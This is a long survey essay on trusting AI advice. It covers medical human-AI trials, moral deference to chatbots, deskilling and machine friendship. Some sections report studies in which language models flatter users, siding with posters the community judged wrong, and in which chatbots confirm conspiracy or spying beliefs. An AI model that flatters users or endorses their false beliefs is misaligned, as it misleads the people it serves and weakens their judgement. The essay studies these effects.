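Lay users often lack the knowledge to apply Lange's conditions. A general chatbot answers questions about drugs and tax with the same fluency, and its answers don't show where its tested competence ends. Few users know its record of errors. It is easier to look for a second authority, but two chatbots trained on similar text may make the same mistake, so a pharmacist is probably a better check than another chatbot. Lange concedes that few current systems meet his standard for an artificial authority,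 and that specialised medical imaging systems come closest. His rule of deferring by default therefore doesn't cover most of what people ask chatbots.

Under the weighing view, a user who knows nothing has very little to weigh. If Teresa's guess about the painkiller is no better than a coin toss, a system that is right 90% of the time is still 90% likely to be right when it contradicts her. Preemption and weighing therefore give the same result. They differ only when she has some evidence of her own, and then much depends on how well she judges it.

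Grundmann thinks that laypeople judge it badly. His *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021) argues that they should typically defer to experts without using their own reasons on the subject, and that urging everyone to think critically about everything helps conspiracy theories spread. The plant example shows how overrating a clue can reduce accuracy. Suppose that, among the disagreements, Teresa notices her heater pattern in 40% of the cases where the system is wrong and 8% of those where it is right. If she overrules the system whenever she notices the pattern, she corrects 30 mistakes and makes 18 new ones, so her total rises from 900 to 912. If the pattern actually appears in 20% of the cases where the system is right, she still corrects 30 mistakes but makes 45 new ones, and her total falls to 885, though she might feel just as sure of herself.

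The gain is small even when Teresa reads the clue correctly, and the loss from misreading it is slightly larger. The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had specialist knowledge, but they overruled correct advice so often that they did not perform as well as the model. Lay users are unlikely to do better by relying on a general feeling that the answer is wrong. A specific fact that the system lacked is a better reason to doubt it. Lange suggests giving the system that fact and asking for a new assessment, which is easy with a chatbot. Teresa could mention the heater without saying what she thinks it means. She would then not have to do the arithmetic, and the model would be less likely to simply echo her opinion.

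### Whether people and AI do better together

If people weighed AI advice well, a person with AI should outperform the AI alone. In medicine, that seldom happens. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) compares clinicians alone, clinicians with AI and the model alone across six clinical settings and 8,723 readings of individual cases. In every setting, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model. For melanoma, AI raised clinicians' performance by about 8 percentage points but left it about 2 points below the model's. That 2-point gap is only about twice its standard error, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but the same order in all six settings is less likely to be due to chance.

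*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews several trials of language models that had similar results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. A year later the same group found that GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about patient care, but the physicians took longer and did not clearly outperform the model. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but again did not clearly outperform the AI alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and better models make fewer errors for physicians to catch.

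Part of the explanation is that people leave many of their own mistakes uncorrected. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians whose initial diagnosis was wrong corrected it with AI help in only 35 to 47% of cases, depending on the physician. They also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. Physicians' confidence may be a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is correct. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomised trial, completed by 76 physicians, that compared using a specialised model and the internet with using the internet alone. The group with the model was more accurate, at about 49%, but its physicians were more often highly confident when they were wrong.

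These results support the track-record argument for routine cases in a domain where the system has proved reliable. They are less informative about cases where the user has information the system lacks. Most such comparisons give the clinician and the model the same images or written case, whereas a doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient is frightened or hiding how much he drinks. A fair test of Lange's fourth condition would need to include evidence of that kind.

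Outside medicine, the order can be different. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* cites a coding benchmark on which the AI agent passed 0.67% of tasks alone, people passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. An agent that passes so few tasks alone is not an authority, but it can still help someone who knows which parts of its work to keep. As coding agents improve, coding results may come to resemble the medical ones.

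Experience changes how often people defer. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the flagged cases, while others accepted nearly all. Patient mortality did not change. The rejection rate may have fallen because the radiologists learned that the system was usually right, or because they grew less inclined to check.

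Another option is to collect the human and AI judgements separately and combine them by a rule, so that people don't have to weigh them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes this and reports that it improves accuracy. Its data include an experiment in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel lesions, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The AI was right 79% of the time. Collecting judgements separately prevents doctors from abandoning a correct answer because of the AI's diagnosis. But with only a yes from Teresa and a no from her 90% system, the best rule would side with the system every time. It could improve on that only if it also used how sure each of them was, or the opinions of several people.

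## Taking moral advice from a machine

Suppose Teresa stops eating meat because a chatbot with a good record told her that eating it is wrong. She has no view of her own about animals, and her only reason is that the chatbot said so. Nobody would mind if she had learned the boiling point of alcohol this way. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give the same example with a friend, a priest or an ethics professor as the adviser, and note that the belief seems odd whoever the adviser is. Philosophers call it moral testimony when people form a moral belief on someone else's word, and they disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with it.

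Teresa might accept the chatbot's verdict only because it knows far more than she does about how farmers keep pigs. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, calls this impure deference, and few people object to it. In pure deference, Teresa would leave the moral reasoning itself to the chatbot. Fileva defends a moderate pessimism about pure deference. She thinks it needs a special justification, unlike ordinary deference about facts, but accepts that there sometimes is one. David Enoch gives the example of a decision with very high stakes, where getting it right may matter more than working it out for oneself.

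### What might be wrong with it

The most popular explanation is that Teresa lacks understanding. Alison Hills argues that someone who knows that an act is wrong, but not why, won't know how to judge a new case. Teresa, for example, would not know what to think about oysters or leather shoes. On this account, an AI adviser is harmless as long as Teresa asks it for reasons and judges them herself, because her belief then no longer rests on its word. Fileva doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains the problem, because people often trust their own moral intuitions without being able to explain them, and hardly anyone thinks that improper.

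Roger Crisp and Robert Howell argue from virtue that good character takes practice, which people miss when they ask someone else for the answer. A chatbot makes this worse than a wise friend does because it is always available. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* finds a similar thought in Adam Smith, who held that people learn to judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial observer would see it, a step they skip when they ask a chatbot. The essay also gives a case for deferring. People give too little weight to large numbers and favour whoever is close to them, so ignoring a better judge could look like negligence. Fileva objects to the virtue account on the grounds that a belief can fall short of what a perfectly wise person would have and still be acceptable.

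Another explanation is authenticity. Andreas Mogensen argues that a moral belief Teresa has copied doesn't express who she is. Fileva replies that authenticity matters little when it conflicts with doing right. If pigs are wronged, it makes little difference to them whether Teresa's restraint is authentic.

Paulina Sliwa, and separately Daniel Groll and Jason Decker, deny that moral testimony is special. Something is wrong with a person who needs to be told that burning cats for fun is wrong, but the same is true of a person who needs to be told that 2 + 2 = 4. On less obvious questions, they think relying on a good source is no more harmful in ethics than in other subjects. Fileva answers that you may let a friend work out the tip just because you can't be bothered, but you may not let the friend settle a moral question for you for that reason.

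If Sliwa is right, whether to defer to a machine's moral advice depends on whether it is a good source. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports a study in which language models favoured inaction and tended to answer "no", even when two versions of a question were logically identical. Newer models may be more consistent. But the argument for deferring on matters of fact relies on a track record, which has to be checked against known answers, and nobody can score an adviser on whether eating meat is wrong without first taking a side. Moral questions with agreed answers could supply a record, but Teresa seldom needs advice on those. So even philosophers who see nothing special about moral testimony have little reason to recommend pure deference to a chatbot on disputed questions.

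Fileva's own explanation is that modern Western societies treat moral inquiry as a shared job, in which every adult has a duty to use their own judgement, partly because a community that consults everybody is more likely to notice when it has gone wrong. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow an adviser that is right 90% of the time, each person does much better, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time. Real people's moral errors are far from independent, so the benefit of consulting everyone is smaller than this. Still, the example suggests a danger specific to AI, because a few companies' models advise a large part of the population, whereas a bad priest misleads only one parish.

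### Designs for a moral adviser

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, start by distinguishing telling from showing. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, her belief depends on his reliability, but if he points at the window, she can see for herself. Landes et al. apply this distinction to several proposals for artificial moral advisers.

The simplest kind of machine adviser gives verdicts, such as "order the vegan pizza". Eric Dietrich took this idea furthest in 2001, arguing that machines would become so morally superior that they should eventually replace us. James Gips had suggested more modestly that people might take guidance from machines because machines are tireless and impartial. Landes and colleagues object that the user learns nothing. If the adviser is right, the user orders the right pizza, but if the adviser later breaks down, she is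 no better at choosing than before.

A second kind of adviser applies the user's own values. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed such a system, as did Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini later. Teresa would rank her values or choose a moral framework, and the system would recommend whatever fits and warn her when bias was likely to distort her judgement. Giubilini and Savulescu would have experts set limits, so that a cruel user couldn't get cruel advice. This design deals best with the worry about authenticity, since the advice follows from what Teresa already cares about. But it doesn't assess whether she should care about it, and people tend to think their own values are better than everyone else's.

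Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an adviser that asks questions as Socrates did. It would give Teresa facts and ask her what she means by a word, why she believes something, and whether she has noticed that two of her claims conflict, but it would leave the decision to her.

Landes and colleagues favour this design as one form of what they call an inspiration machine, which aims to make people think for themselves and want to act well. They concede that wording does little to determine whether a machine achieves this. The question "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as an order, while a flat claim that steak is right because it gives the most pleasure might make Teresa see how weak her usual excuse is. Because she judges the output herself, its source doesn't need to be sincere or even competent. But she has to treat the output as something to think about, which designers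 control only in part. Users will obey a machine they respect too much and ignore one they respect too little.

These authors rank the designs by how they affect the user's character and ignore how they affect other people. If Teresa is about to send her sister a vicious message at midnight, a blunt "don't" may help the sister more than a series of good questions. A verdict is easier to defend when someone else would be harmed and there is no time to reflect, much as Enoch's exception allows.

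### Do people defer to AI moral advice?

Landes, Francis and Everett ran three experiments in Britain on how people respond to moral advice from a machine, using everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one conflict, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

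In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice, and the supposed author made no significant difference. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100) and, when the advice was generous, as more trustworthy. "Equally persuasive" is a little strong for a study of this size, because the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 11 points either way on the difference between the two advisers, almost as large as the effect of the advice.

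The second study, with 490 people, tested whether a bad record would make the chatbot's advice less persuasive. Participants judged a dilemma, put questions of their own to the chatbot, and then judged the dilemma again after reading its advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless for half of them. It told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated the useless version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, against 38 for the helpful version. But the final advice still swayed both groups. Selfish and generous advice pushed answers about 24 points apart among people who had used the helpful chatbot and about 29 points apart among those who had used the useless one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

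In the third study, 663 people received only selfish advice, from a chatbot that had so far been helpful. One group got plausible reasons for the advice. Another got no reasons, only the recommendation and a restatement of the dilemma. A third got absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness. The averages imply that advice with plausible reasons moved them about 10 points, which was not significantly more than advice without reasons. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from selfishness. The researchers had not predicted this backfire in their preregistered plan, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

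Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough, as long as nothing in it looks plainly wrong. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, also found that their 1,269 participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether it seemed to come from a chatbot or a human. They suggest that advice may simply offer an easy way out of a dilemma.

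The evidence for deference is weaker than it looks. No group in the third study judged the dilemma twice without a recommendation, so some of the change in people's judgments may have come from judging it again. The padding also repeated that the laptop would fetch $300 rather than $200, which is the main reason for selling it online. A bare recommendation may have prompted people to give that reason more weight, in which case they were responding to the reason rather than deferring to the chatbot. Plausible reasons may have added little because participants had already thought of them.

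Landes and colleagues count it as deference when someone gives testimony considerable weight as evidence. Zagzebski's preemption requires much more, and an average shift of 7 points in 100 falls far short of it. The results are consistent with people treating a recommendation as one consideration among others. But they also suggest that people were poor at judging how much weight to give it, since a chatbot that had just recommended interpretive dance influenced them as much as a sensible one.

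### Distrust without resistance

People say they distrust moral advice from machines. Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 people in total, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*. In the two largest, with 1,008 and 1,030 participants, human and AI advisers gave identical advice on dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding nearby. Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it in future, and would blame someone more for following it. Even when they agreed with the advice, they were less confident that they would agree next time if it came from an AI.

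Part of the explanation may be that people expect machines to give utilitarian advice, which favours whatever produces the most good overall, even if that means killing one person to save several. Participants generally trusted utilitarian advisers less, whether human or AI, except in dilemmas where the death was only a side effect of saving others. They were also more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice. In the last study, 377 people compared four unnamed advisers, and 48.5% thought the one that always chose the utilitarian option was the most likely to be a machine.

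These results are compatible with those of Landes and colleagues, because Myers and Everett measured what people thought of the adviser, not whether the advice changed their minds. In the laptop study, participants rated the AI as less reliable but still gave answers in line with its advice. Distrust may keep some people from asking a chatbot, but it seems to offer little protection once they have read the answer.

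### Flattering advice about quarrels

The philosophers worry that Teresa will replace her own judgement with the machine's. A sycophantic chatbot can do nearly the opposite, repeating her own judgement back to her in a way that looks like independent support. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and how it affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

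Researchers compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one post by somebody who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Current models may flatter less than these did, but that is a separate question from how flattery affects people.

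Cheng and colleagues tested that in three experiments in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the effect of the flattering version relative to the critical one, on seven-point scales.

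| Experiment | People | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, "AI" or "human" reply | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

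The effect was smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the whole history, but a shift of half a point after one short chat is not trivial. It is less clear how much of the effect is due to flattery. Every comparison group met a critical adviser, so criticism that made people less sure of themselves may explain as much of the difference as flattery does. The researchers had tried neutral replies and found that readers often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who felt vindicated may have been right.

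Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not significantly reduce its influence, and a colder tone didn't help either. Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI would therefore do little to prevent this harm. A rule against moral verdicts would also do little if the chatbot could still tell Teresa that her anger was understandable. The adviser that applies its user's own values seems especially prone to causing this harm, because it would start from the user's side of the story.

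A Socratic adviser would give better advice, but it may attract few users. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the flattering chatbot again. Some called it objective or fair. Its replies were also less likely to consider the other person's point of view, so before asking whether she was right to shout at her sister, Teresa could ask the chatbot to make the best case for her sister. Cheng and colleagues did not test this approach.

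## When reliance weakens a person's own judgement and skill

Suppose a chatbot gives Teresa sound answers every day and never flatters her. She might still become unable to manage without it, or stop making her own decisions. People use the word "dependence" for both, and also for merely using a tool a lot.

### Using a tool, losing a skill, losing direction

A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may no longer be able to cross her own city with a map. She has lost a skill, but she still decides where to go. A man who asks a chatbot whether he may go out, what to eat and whether to shower first may still be able to make these decisions as well as he ever did, but he has stopped making them. Practice would restore the driver's map-reading, but it would do little for the man.

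Heavy use doesn't have to weaken a person's judgement or skill. Teresa could let the chatbot add up her delivery notes for years and still spot a wrong total, especially if she keeps doing a few by hand.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The first condition is very broad, since anyone relying on an out-of-date map would count as slightly disempowered. But the definition sensibly treats someone who has GPS and can no longer steer by the stars as no less in charge of their life. On this view, a lost skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge what is important to them or act on that judgement.

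Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a problem in itself either. Children defer to their parents, and some adults freely enter relationships in which somebody else gives the orders. Even the man who asks permission might be playing a game he chose and can stop.

### Vallor on moral deskilling

Moral skill looks like one of the skills people can't do without. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, which predates today's chatbots, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2014) argued that nobody develops practical wisdom or a virtuous character without first acquiring moral skills. Those skills take practice, so a technology that removes the occasions for practice threatens character as well. Her examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green extends the argument to AI that makes decisions for people. He thinks they will lose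 their skill at moral decisions unless they make an effort to keep it.

Suppose Teresa has a chatbot write every apology she sends. After a few years she has apologised dozens of times without once working out what the other person minded. Her loss of sensitivity to other people's feelings would be harder to detect than the driver's loss, which the driver discovers when the battery dies, because Teresa would need some of that sensitivity to notice she had lost it.

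Vallor did not think the decline was inevitable. She thought the same technologies could improve moral skills, though she saw market and cultural forces pushing the other way. Some evidence supports the hopeful possibility. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large gain. Sounding empathic is only part of moral skill, but these people did the practice themselves, unlike Teresa with her apologies.

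Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stunting individual character. An army of conscientious officers might still act badly because questioning a target is no longer part of anyone's job. If Hovd is right, telling individuals to practise won't help much. Curzer (2018), in *Yesterday's virtue ethicists meet tomorrow's high tech*, responds to a later book of Vallor's by arguing that the virtues must change with technology. Some of what looks like moral decline could then be the loss of a skill that suited older circumstances.

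For now, the argument also rests mostly on analogy with skills that are easier to measure, rather than on direct evidence. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *TWCF Project Description*, from the Australian National University, treats it as an open question whether automating moral decisions reduces moral skill. People who delegate some moral decisions still make many others at work and at home, which may give them enough practice to maintain the skill.

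### Doctors who had worked with AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using an AI detection system in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the system was on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

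The detection rate fell by a fifth within months, which would be alarming if AI use caused it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, perhaps partly because those earlier rates were unusually high. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

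Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but trials usually find that such systems raise the rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may exaggerate the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working unaided. A change in patients or workload would also explain why the rates were low both with and without the AI after it was introduced.

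The study doesn't show a lasting loss. The doctors were still using AI on other days, and nobody tested whether their detection rate recovered after they stopped using it. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the problem was attention, which might return faster than a forgotten technique.

A longer study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed over 4,700 matched examinations. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved. This study was also observational, and some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system. The editorial links the decline in the Polish study to less experienced doctors, although the doctors in that study had an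 average of 27.6 years of experience.

### Learners who never acquire the skill

Randomised trials are better at isolating the effect of AI, but most of them study people who are learning or practising something for a few minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants solved fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who had worked without it. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, and people who had been given the AI skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for those who had not.

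These people had probably missed some practice or no longer felt like trying, since they could skip problems without penalty. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen a machine finish a task in seconds, doing it unaided feels slower and harder, which makes the machine more tempting the next time. People who never struggle alone may also not find out what they can do.

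Other trials have tested people later or on harder material. Fan's review covers trials by Bastani and colleagues, by Contractor and Reyes, and by Barcaui. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, then tested them on it.

| Trial | People | What they were learning | Test without AI | Result with AI, compared with no AI |
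|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 | School mathematics | Exam after practice | 17% lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | A programming library | Straight afterwards | 50% against 67% |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Material for a supervised test | Up to one week later | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| Barcaui | 120 | Undergraduate coursework | 45 days later | 11 percentage points lower |

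Only Barcaui's trial shows a deficit after more than a week, but the students in it had learned or retained less of some new material, which is different from losing an ability they already had. Ke and colleagues call the failure to acquire a skill in the first place "never-skilling". Contractor and Reyes found a gain instead, most of which remained after a week. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that the recent mathematics, reading and programming experiments do not by themselves establish durable skill loss.

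Some results show no harm, or harm that may have another cause. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI did no worse once they no longer had it, and less educated participants did slightly better, but the follow-up questions concerned the task they had just finished. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but they had chosen to ask, so they may have been weaker from the start.

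The kind of help seems to matter a good deal. Bastani and colleagues gave another group of pupils a version of the same model that offered hints instead of solutions. These pupils improved even more during practice and showed no detectable deficit in the exam. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those who used the AI in ways that kept them thinking, such as asking for explanations, averaged 65 to 86% on the quiz, depending on the pattern of use. Those who left most of the writing or debugging to it averaged 24 to 39%. But only 26 programmers had the AI, and they were spread over six patterns of use that they chose themselves.

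Withholding answers can also backfire. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students. Students who received direct feedback had roughly three times the odds of revising their work compared with those who received prompts that only encouraged reflection. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts, and a Socratic adviser could leave a novice stuck in the same way.

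The AI company Anthropic reports in its summary of Shen and Tamkin's trial that the gap was largest on debugging questions. Programmers need debugging skills to notice when an AI's code is wrong, so losing those skills, or never acquiring them, is more serious than being unable to steer by the stars. The people who have to check AI-written code may be getting less and less practice at debugging.

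### Signs of lost direction in 1.5 million conversations

Tests of fractions and code can't show whether people have stopped directing their own lives. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from a week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models do the reading. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential distortion:

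- **Reality:** the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, as when the chatbot confirms that relatives are spying on them.
- **Value judgement:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, perhaps asking whether a partner is "toxic" and accepting the verdict.
- **Action:** the user hands over decisions or acts that express their values, for example by sending a lover messages that the chatbot has written word for word.

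Of the three types of severe potential, distorting reality was the most common. It appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), which would be about 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. The other two types were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

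In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. This doesn't mean that the chatbot caused it. The researchers recorded severe vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependency and treating the AI as an authority because they expected these conditions to make harm more likely. Potential distortion was more common where they were present.

The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare the chatbot to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes the patient's beliefs about their own health. A doctor could use this power to disempower the patient, but a good one doesn't. The researchers found signs of actual distortion in users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and in their actions in 0.018%, but none in their value judgements. Some users regretted sending messages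 the chatbot had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". Others had acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and most of them still believed the theories.

The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. The figures for potential harm could be too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but being within one level is a loose standard on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe reality cases.

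In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations with actual distortion of values or actions scored well below average, partly because the researchers had used expressions of regret to identify them. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more restrained reply. Still, the pattern fits the experiments on flattering advice.

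### Whether the person would endorse it on reflection

People's considered judgement may be a better guide than their approval at the end of a chat. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document that the company uses in training, contains such a test: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. This is different if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

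The test deals well with the simpler cases, which a fixed limit on use would treat alike. The driver can endorse her reliance on navigation, and Teresa can endorse never adding up another delivery note. An apprentice bookkeeper who got the same totals from the same chatbot probably couldn't endorse that reliance, because she is trying to learn the job.

But relying on AI can change the person who reflects on that reliance, making them more likely to endorse it. Someone whose chatbot has confirmed a conspiracy theory will endorse relying on the chatbot, since it seems to be the only truthful source. If Liu and colleagues are right about effort, a heavy user will overestimate how hard the work would be without help. If Vallor is right, a person may lose some of the moral skill that good reflection requires.

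Anthropic's exception for dependence that isn't in the person's interest offers some protection here, because it applies whether or not the person would endorse the dependence. But it requires the chatbot to judge people's interests for them, often from a single conversation, and Anthropic warns against paternalism in the same document.

However, a change in the person doesn't by itself discredit their later endorsement of the reliance. Learning to read also changes people, and they are right to be glad of it afterwards. Asking what they would have said beforehand doesn't settle the matter either. Many drivers would once have been sorry to hear that they would forget how to read a map, but they don't miss the skill now.

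A more informative test would be whether people still endorse their reliance after seeing what they lose by it. Teresa could add up the notes herself for a week, find out how slow and how accurate she is, and then decide. The man who asks permission could make his own choices for some days and then talk it over with a friend. If he asked the chatbot whether he relied on it too much, he would be deferring to it again. An old skill may take longer than a week to return, and the first days without any habit are unpleasant, but the trial would give both of them some evidence that doesn't come from the chatbot.

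Even a well-informed person who accepts losing a skill through reliance on AI can accept it only for themselves. An endoscopist might accept, after careful thought, that she will become worse at finding adenomas unaided, but a patient she examines when the system is down has not agreed to that.

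## Whether a machine can be a friend

After a year of evening talks with a chatbot, Teresa might call it her friend. People do grow attached to machines. In an essay published by the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher John Danaher recalls that soldiers in Iraq gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a military funeral with a 21-gun salute. Philosophers disagree about whether such an attachment could ever be a friendship.

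### The argument from Aristotle

Aristotle distinguished three kinds of friendship. In friendships of utility and of pleasure, people value what they get from each other. In friendships of virtue, they value each other's character and wish each other well for the other's own sake. Danaher says his tennis partner could lie to him about his job and family without spoiling the game, but the same lies from a virtue friend would be a serious betrayal. Most of those who write on the subject accept that a machine can be useful or enjoyable company, so the argument concerns the third kind:

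1. Friendship in the highest sense requires mutual goodwill, authenticity (friends show themselves as they are) and rough equality.
2. Machines cannot meet all of these conditions.
3. So machines cannot be friends in the highest sense.

Danaher's version adds that friends must interact in varied circumstances. Critics of machine friendship have an easier task than its defenders because they need to find only one unmet condition. Defenders have to show that machines meet every condition, or that friendship doesn't require the ones they fail.

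Equality is the easiest condition to dispute. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), Danaher points out that some of his friends are more sociable or more dexterous than he is, and that robots likewise surpass people at some things and fall short at others. Ryland objects in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* (2021) that abilities are the wrong measure. If Ann has legal rights and social standing that Catherine lacks, the two are unequal however well their talents balance, and robots currently have a very different standing from people. Danaher's test would also make an iPhone our equal. But Ryland accepts that people make friends across large social differences, so inequality alone doesn't rule out friendship with a machine.

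The condition about varied circumstances has become easier to meet since 2019, when Danaher expected robots to have narrow abilities for some time. Teresa has her chatbot add up her delivery notes, asks it about her tablets and tells it about her sister, which covers more of her life than many of her human friends see. But the chatbot only talks about these things, and Ryland thinks friends have to take part in what they do together and enjoy it. Whether a chatbot can enjoy anything is part of the dispute about goodwill.

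### Behaviour as evidence of goodwill

Danaher's main reply concerns goodwill and authenticity. Nobody can look into another person's mind. Teresa believes her oldest friend wishes her well because the friend has said and done the right things for years and rarely shown any sign of another motive. Danaher argues that if such consistent behaviour is enough to establish goodwill between people, it should be enough for a robot that behaves the same way.

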